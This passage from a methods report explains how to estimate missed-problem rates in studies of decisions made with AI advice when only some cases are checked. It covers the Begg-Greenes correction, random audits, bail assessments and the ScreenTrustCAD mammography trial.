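The proxy can also be too narrow. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that risk models for child-abuse hotlines predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Many children at risk need other help, so a hotline worker who rightly sends a social worker to such a family will seem to have made a mistake if the child stays at home.

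In Dane County, the recorded decision is also a proxy, because some people on cash bail pay it and go free, while some with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration or other authorities want to hold them. Someone in jail has little chance to commit a new crime, so the trial may count a signature bond as a correct release even though the person was never released. The analysis also leaves out the judge's orders for monitoring, drug tests or no contact with a certain person. If the assessment prompted more of these orders, it could have changed defendants' behaviour without changing the choice between a signature bond and cash bail, and the proof's main assumption would fail.

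### When one potential outcome isn't enough

Even a perfect record of crime might not settle whether a decision was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision only by what would happen on a signature bond, and acknowledge that the right decision may also depend on what would happen on cash bail. Earlier work by some of the same researchers distinguished three kinds of defendant:

| Kind of defendant | On a signature bond | On cash bail |
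|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
| Risky | New crime | New crime |

The trial's scoring counts cash bail as correct for both preventable and risky defendants, even though it doesn't stop a risky defendant from committing a crime. By Imai's counts, 110 of the 481 people given cash bail (23%) committed a new crime. Most of them would presumably have done so on a signature bond too.

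The table leaves out a fourth possibility. A defendant might offend only because of cash bail, perhaps after losing a job while in jail. The trial's scoring would treat cash bail as needless in this case, as it would for a safe defendant, even though it caused a crime.

If cash bail always prevented new crimes, every defendant would be either safe or preventable, and the outcome on a signature bond would be enough to tell them apart. The supplement calls this a strong assumption, and the 110 new crimes show it doesn't hold in Dane County. Researchers who want to use both potential outcomes need other assumptions about how the two are related, because they never see the same person under both decisions.

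Neither outcome includes everything a judge has to consider. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that judges must balance public safety and the running of the courts against the costs of jailing people. A judge might release a defendant with young children despite some risk of a minor theft. If the theft took place, the study would record a wrongful release, even though the judge might still think the decision was right.

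## Estimating error rates when checking is incomplete

Checking cannot reveal how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But in medicine, researchers can usually check at least some of the patients no one flagged, and use the results to estimate how many problems the unchecked patients have. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how researchers choose which patients to check, and the estimate is very imprecise when they find few misses.

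### The Begg-Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for partial verification in 1983. To apply it, researchers divide the cases into groups, for example by test result, and work out what share of the verified cases in each group have a problem. They then multiply this share by the size of the whole group, including the unverified cases.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan. Doctors biopsy most of the patients with an abnormal scan but only a tenth of those with a normal one.

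| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased, among biopsied | Estimated diseased, all | Estimated healthy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 (67%) | 67 | 33 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 50 | 350 |

Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. Based on the estimates for all 500 patients, its sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and its specificity is 350/383, or 91%. The scan therefore appears to miss much more disease and raise far fewer false alarms than the biopsied patients alone would suggest.

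Weighting each verified patient by the inverse of their chance of being verified gives the same answer. Doctors biopsied one in ten patients with a normal scan, so each biopsied patient in that group counts as ten, and the five missed cases become 50. Each biopsied patient with an abnormal scan counts as 100/75, or 1.33, patients, so the 50 detected cases become 67.

Weighting is convenient when the chance of verification varies between patients, for instance with age, because each patient can have a separate weight. Researchers can instead use the verified patients to predict which of the others have the disease. Alonzo recommends "doubly robust" methods, which combine the two approaches. In large samples, they give the right answer if either the model of who gets verified or the model of who has the disease is correct.

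### When the checked cases are not typical

The correction works only if the verified cases in each group are representative of the unverified ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", although verification needn't be random. It may depend on anything the researchers have recorded and used in the correction, such as the flag, the decision or the patient's age, but not on anything else related to the disease.

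This assumption fails when a clinician's unrecorded suspicion affects who gets tested. Suppose that in the running example a hospital later tests 100 of the 9,247 double-negative patients because a nurse or family doctor is still worried about them, and 10 of the 100 have a problem. Applying this 10% rate to the whole group, the correction estimates 925 misses and an omission error rate of 925/945, or 98%. The group actually contains only 30 misses, including the 10 these tests found.

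If the records show which patients caused concern, researchers can treat those 100 as a separate group. This removes the error, but it leaves 9,147 double-negative patients whom nobody has checked. Alonzo advises researchers to record every factor that may affect who gets verified, which requires planning before the study starts.

Partial verification alone doesn't distort the share of positive results that are correct, but de Groot and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when doctors also use other information about the patient to decide whom to refer.

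Researchers who suspect such a problem but can't measure it can use a form of sensitivity analysis to calculate how much it would matter. Alonzo describes a 1993 method by Xiao-Hua Zhou that starts from an assumed ratio, which is how many times more likely a diseased patient is to be verified than a healthy patient with the same test result. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the odds of disease among biopsied patients with a normal scan are 5 to 35. Dividing these odds by the ratio gives the odds for all 400 patients with a normal scan.

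| How much likelier diseased patients were to have a biopsy after a normal scan | Estimated missed cases | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50 | 57% |
| 2 times | 27 | 71% |
| 3 times | 18 | 79% |
| 5 times | 11 | 86% |

If doctors were fairly good at telling which patients with normal scans were ill, the standard correction makes the scan look much worse than it is. Researchers can't tell from the data which row is right, and Alonzo notes that they seldom know the ratio.

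### What the data allow if nobody checks the double-negative cases

The correction needs some verified cases in every group. If researchers verify only the cases that the AI flagged or people acted on, they have no verified double-negative cases and so no share to multiply by 9,247. Cronin and Vickers suspect that no statistical method can overcome this.

Researchers can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values of each rate. People acted on 20 problems that the AI didn't flag. If none of the 9,247 double-negative cases has a problem, the omission error rate is 0/20, or 0%. If all of them do, it is 9,247/9,267, or 99.8%. The data alone can't narrow this range. Sensitivity could likewise be anywhere from 155/9,417, or 2%, to 155/170, or 91%.

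Andrzej Kosinski and Huiman Barnhart proposed plotting every combination of sensitivity and specificity that the data allow, and Alonzo applies this to the stress echocardiography study discussed earlier. The scan's sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%, depending on how many of the 409 unchecked patients had the disease.

The extremes are usually implausible, and outside knowledge can exclude them. Suppose researchers estimate from a disease registry that between 180 and 250 of the 10,000 people in the running example have a problem. They have already confirmed 170, so the decision-makers must have missed between 10 and 80, and the omission error rate is between 33% and 80%.

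Knowing only that misses are rare doesn't help much in estimating the omission error rate, because 21 misses among the 9,247 double-negative cases, or about one in 440, would be enough to push it above 50%.

### A random audit

Verifying a random sample of the double-negative cases gives researchers much better information. Random selection prevents anyone's suspicion from affecting which cases are checked, so the correction's main assumption holds by design.

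Suppose auditors verify all the flagged or acted-on cases in the running example, plus a random 925 of the 9,247 double-negative cases. On average, they would find about three misses in the random sample.

| Type of case | Cases | Verified | Problems found | Estimated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, acted on | 233 | 233 | 135 | 135 |
| Flagged, left alone | 407 | 407 | 15 | 15 |
| AI silent, acted on | 113 | 113 | 20 | 20 |
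| AI silent, left alone | 9,247 | 925 | 3 | 30 |

Each of the three misses the audit found stands for about ten, so the estimate is 30 misses and an omission error rate of 30/50, or 60%. This is correct, but the researchers can't be sure of it. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 88 misses, or an omission error rate of about 24% to 81%. If the audit had found one miss, the estimated rate would have been 33%, and with six it would have been 75%.

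An audit that finds no misses can still leave many undetected. If there are 30 misses, a random tenth of the cases has about a 4% chance of containing none of them. When the sample contains none, the 95% interval for the total number of misses runs from 0 to about 37, so an omission error rate of 60% is still possible.

The correction must group cases by both the flag and the decision. If the researchers group them only by whether people acted, they overestimate the misses. Among the 9,654 cases that people left alone, they have verified 1,332 and found 18 problems, which the correction scales up to about 130 misses instead of 45. Sensitivity then appears to be 54% instead of 77.5%. This happens because the researchers verified every flagged case but only a tenth of the others, so flagged cases are heavily over-represented among the 1,332.

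An audit also needs a reference standard that almost never mistakes a clear case for a problem. An expert panel with a specificity of 99% would wrongly find about nine problems among the 925 audited cases, three times the number of real ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction could adjust for these false positives only if the researchers knew the panel's specificity almost exactly.

Patients may also refuse the extra test. If those who feel unwell accept more readily, the verified cases are not a random sample, even though the researchers chose patients at random. Cronin and Vickers add that a random audit sends people with no sign of disease for procedures that can be uncomfortable and cause complications. An audit is much easier to justify when it requires only a second look at a scan or a record, but the second look may miss the same faint tumour that the first one missed.

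### Why a few misses make the result unstable

In the 500-patient example, the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a few patients. It is 57% if five of the 40 biopsied patients with a normal scan have the disease, 77% if two do, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do.

Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. A 2004 study of a self-sampling test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, and among those 122, no one with a negative test had the disease. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single miss would have reduced the sensitivity to 70%. The correction was much more stable in a study of heart scans in which doctors had confirmed 32 misses. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and it would have been 68% with 25 misses and 62% with 40.

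Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease. The test had a true area under the curve of 0.750, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. About 10% of people were verified, and people with higher scores were more likely to be among them. Verification depended only on the score, so the correction's main assumption held. Even so, when they drew the verified cases five times from the same data, the corrected area ranged from 0.550 (nearly useless) to 0.852 (very good).

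Over 2,000 simulated studies, the corrected results were right on average, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. Cronin and Vickers compare this precision to that of a study with only 100 people, all verified.

Only 77% of the usual "95%" confidence intervals contained the true value. Cronin and Vickers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the study's own data to see how much the result varies. If the data contain no misses, none of the new samples can contain any, so the result looks more certain than it is.

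Verifying more people helped only if the checks reached those with low scores:

| People verified | How the simulation spread the checks | Middle 95% of corrected areas | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mostly high scores | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 10% | Fairly evenly | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Mostly high scores, some low | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost only the upper 60% of scores | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

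About 500 checks spread over all scores gave better results than about 3,000 that left out people with the lowest scores. A study of AI advice that verifies thousands of flagged cases, but hardly any that both the person and the AI judged negative, has the same weakness as the larger set.

### Choosing the size of an audit and the cases to check

Cronin and Vickers make no specific recommendation on how large a random audit should be. The precision depends mainly on how many misses the audit finds, so researchers have to begin with a guess at how common misses are. In the running example, larger audits would on average give these results:

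| Double-negative cases audited | Misses found | 95% interval for all misses | 95% interval for omission error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 925 | 3 | 6 to 88 | 24% to 81% |
| 1,849 | 6 | 11 to 65 | 36% to 77% |
| 4,624 | 15 | 17 to 49 | 46% to 71% |

The intervals for the larger audits are somewhat too wide because the calculation treats the audited cases as a tiny part of the total. Even after checking half of the double-negative cases, though, the researchers still couldn't tell whether people missed more or fewer than half of the problems the AI didn't flag.

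They can get more from the same number of checks by auditing riskier cases more heavily. Many AI systems give every case a score and flag only those above a threshold. Suppose that 1,000 of the double-negative cases have scores just below the threshold and contain 24 of the 30 misses, while the other 8,247 cases contain six. With 925 checks, the standard error of the estimated number of misses would be:

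| Checks among the 1,000 riskier cases | Checks among the other 8,247 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 825 | 16 |
| 380 | 545 | 11 |
| 700 | 225 | 15 |

The allocation in the middle row gives an estimate about as precise as one from a simple random audit of 1,800 cases. It follows the standard survey sampling rule of making the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times the square root of the share expected to have a problem. Concentrating the checks further on the riskier cases loses most of the gain in precision. With only 225 checks among the less risky cases, a single miss found there would count as 37, so the estimate would depend heavily on whether the checks found one.

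If researchers weight each group according to its chance of verification, a poor guess about which cases are risky makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If they leave out low-scoring cases altogether, however, the estimate may be biased. Those cases may include the problems that the AI is worst at recognising, and people who rely on it to flag problems are likely to miss them too.

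Lawyers use a similar check when software searches a large collection of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents the software discarded and use the number of relevant ones to estimate how many it missed.

Medical researchers do the same with software that searches health records for people with a certain disease. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the software selects 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers read the records of 50 selected patients and 50 unselected ones, and find the disease in 49 of the selected and three of the unselected. The software's sensitivity appears to be 49/52, or 94%. But the reviewers read half of the selected records and only one in 20 of the rest, so the 49 patients represent 98 and the three represent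 60. The corrected sensitivity is 98/158, or 62%.

Bhasin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 68% for the corrected figure, which is much too narrow for an estimate based on three missed patients. Their interval for the share of unselected patients without the disease is 83.8% to 97.9%. The software could have missed between 21 and 162 patients, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 38% to 82%.

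### Comparisons that need no audit

Researchers who only want to know whether people do better with AI can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the numbers of confirmed problems, 155 with AI and 140 without it. They don't need to know that each group has 200 problems, because the total cancels out of the ratio:

(155/200) / (140/200) = 155/140 = 1.11

The same method gives the ratio of the false alarm rates. There are 191 false alarms with AI and 196 without it, and both groups have the same number of clear cases, so the ratio is 191/196, or 0.97.

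Arthur Schatzkin and colleagues described this way of comparing screening tests in 1987, and Margaret Pepe and Todd Alonzo developed it further in 2001.

The ratio would still be 1.11 if there were 500 problems instead of 200 and the sensitivities were only 31% and 28%.

The difference between the two groups' counts is more useful for studying omission errors. Since both groups have the same number of problems, a group that finds 15 more also misses 15 fewer. If researchers run the AI on both groups' cases, they can compare only the problems it doesn't flag. People acted on 20 of these with AI and 25 without, so there were five extra misses caused by the AI not flagging a problem. Counting these extra misses doesn't require an audit, but measuring the 60% omission error rate does. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same reasoning to study bail decisions.

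All of this depends on random assignment. The groups must also be the same size, or the researchers must compare rates per case. They must verify acted-on cases equally thoroughly in both groups. Even then, harmless tumours can inflate the ratio.

Chance also affects the comparison, because random groups have equal numbers of problems only on average. With 10,000 cases in each group, the ratio of 1.11 would have a 95% interval from about 0.88 to 1.39, and a difference between 20 and 25 could easily be due to chance.

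### ScreenTrustCAD

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD made this comparison more precise by having different readers judge the same women. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram independently. If any of the three found it abnormal, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's output in front of them and decided whether to recall the woman. If doctors still suspected cancer after further imaging, they did a biopsy.

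The researchers could then count what each combination of readers would have found:

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with an abnormal reading | 4,104 | 4,972 | 1.21 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 0.94 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 1.04 |

Dembrower and colleagues didn't report sensitivity or specificity, because nobody had checked whether the women with three normal readings had cancer. The ratios they reported show that replacing one radiologist with the AI led to slightly more detected cancers and slightly fewer needless recalls.

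The 95% interval for the ratio of cancers found by the two pairs of readers was 1.00 to 1.09. If the same counts had come from two separate groups of women, the interval would have been about 0.88 to 1.24. Both pairs found the same 242 cancers, so they differed only on the other 27. The AI found 19 that both radiologists missed, and the second radiologist found 8 that the first radiologist and the AI missed.

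The method works best if every abnormal reading leads to the reference standard, and in this trial many didn't. Only the AI found the mammogram abnormal for 1,898 women, and the discussions led to a recall for 87 of them (5%). When at least one radiologist had found the mammogram abnormal, 40% were recalled. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists were quicker to dismiss a finding when they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing, which would make the AI look worse than it is. Cancer was more common among the women recalled because of the AI alone (22%, compared with 15%), which fits this explanation. But the AI may instead have raised many weak suspicions that the radiologists were right to dismiss.

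The ratios therefore describe the whole procedure, including the discussion, and not the first readings alone.

Reading the same mammograms in different ways also prevents researchers from later comparing how many interval cancers each pair of readers would have left, because every woman benefited from all three readings. MASAI could make that comparison because it assigned women to separate groups.

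ScreenTrustCAD used the AI as an independent reader, and the radiologists didn't see its output until the discussion. In a similar study of AI advice, one radiologist could read each mammogram with the AI and another without it, and researchers could investigate every woman whom either radiologist wanted to recall. Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe (2002), in *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests*, explain how to choose the sample size for studies that verify only people with at least one positive result. For ScreenTrustCAD, Dembrower and colleagues calculated that 55,000 women would give them an 87% chance of showing that the AI and one radiologist found at most 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists. They assumed that 0.5% of the women had cancer and that the AI would slightly raise the number found.

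Researchers can't always apply both methods to everyone. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* gives the example of two cervical cancer tests, the standard Pap test and the newer ThinPrep. The natural alternative is to randomise people into separate groups, one for each method, but these groups need to be much larger for the same precision.

### What studies should report

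Readers can judge an estimated error rate only if they know which cases the researchers verified. STARD, the main checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers part of this. In *The STARD reporting checklist*, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to explain how they handled missing and inconclusive results from the reference standard, and to state who was unaware of which results.

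Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, adapted the STARD checklist for AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, STARD-AI keeps the original's core principles and adds emphasis on where the data came from, how people labelled them, whether researchers tested the AI on outside data, and whether the AI is fair. The labelling matters most here because the labels are often the reference standard.

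STARD-AI is for studies of an AI's accuracy. Researchers who study people's decisions with AI advice can still use it if they treat the person and the AI together as the test, but they should add some details. The most useful would be a table like the one for the random audit above, which shows how many cases had each combination of flag and decision, how many the researchers verified, and how many had a problem. Readers could then repeat the correction, see how few misses it is based on, and try other assumptions. The published results of the later Penda trial don't allow this.

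*Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* recommends two tools for judging bias in studies. QUADAS-C is for comparisons, including those between readers with and without AI. Reviewers use it to check whether the study assigned cases at random or used the same cases for both sides of the comparison, and whether readers knew the other result. With QUADAS-3, reviewers judge each relevant estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one rating. This suits studies of AI advice well, because the same study can give a sound commission error rate and no usable omission error rate.
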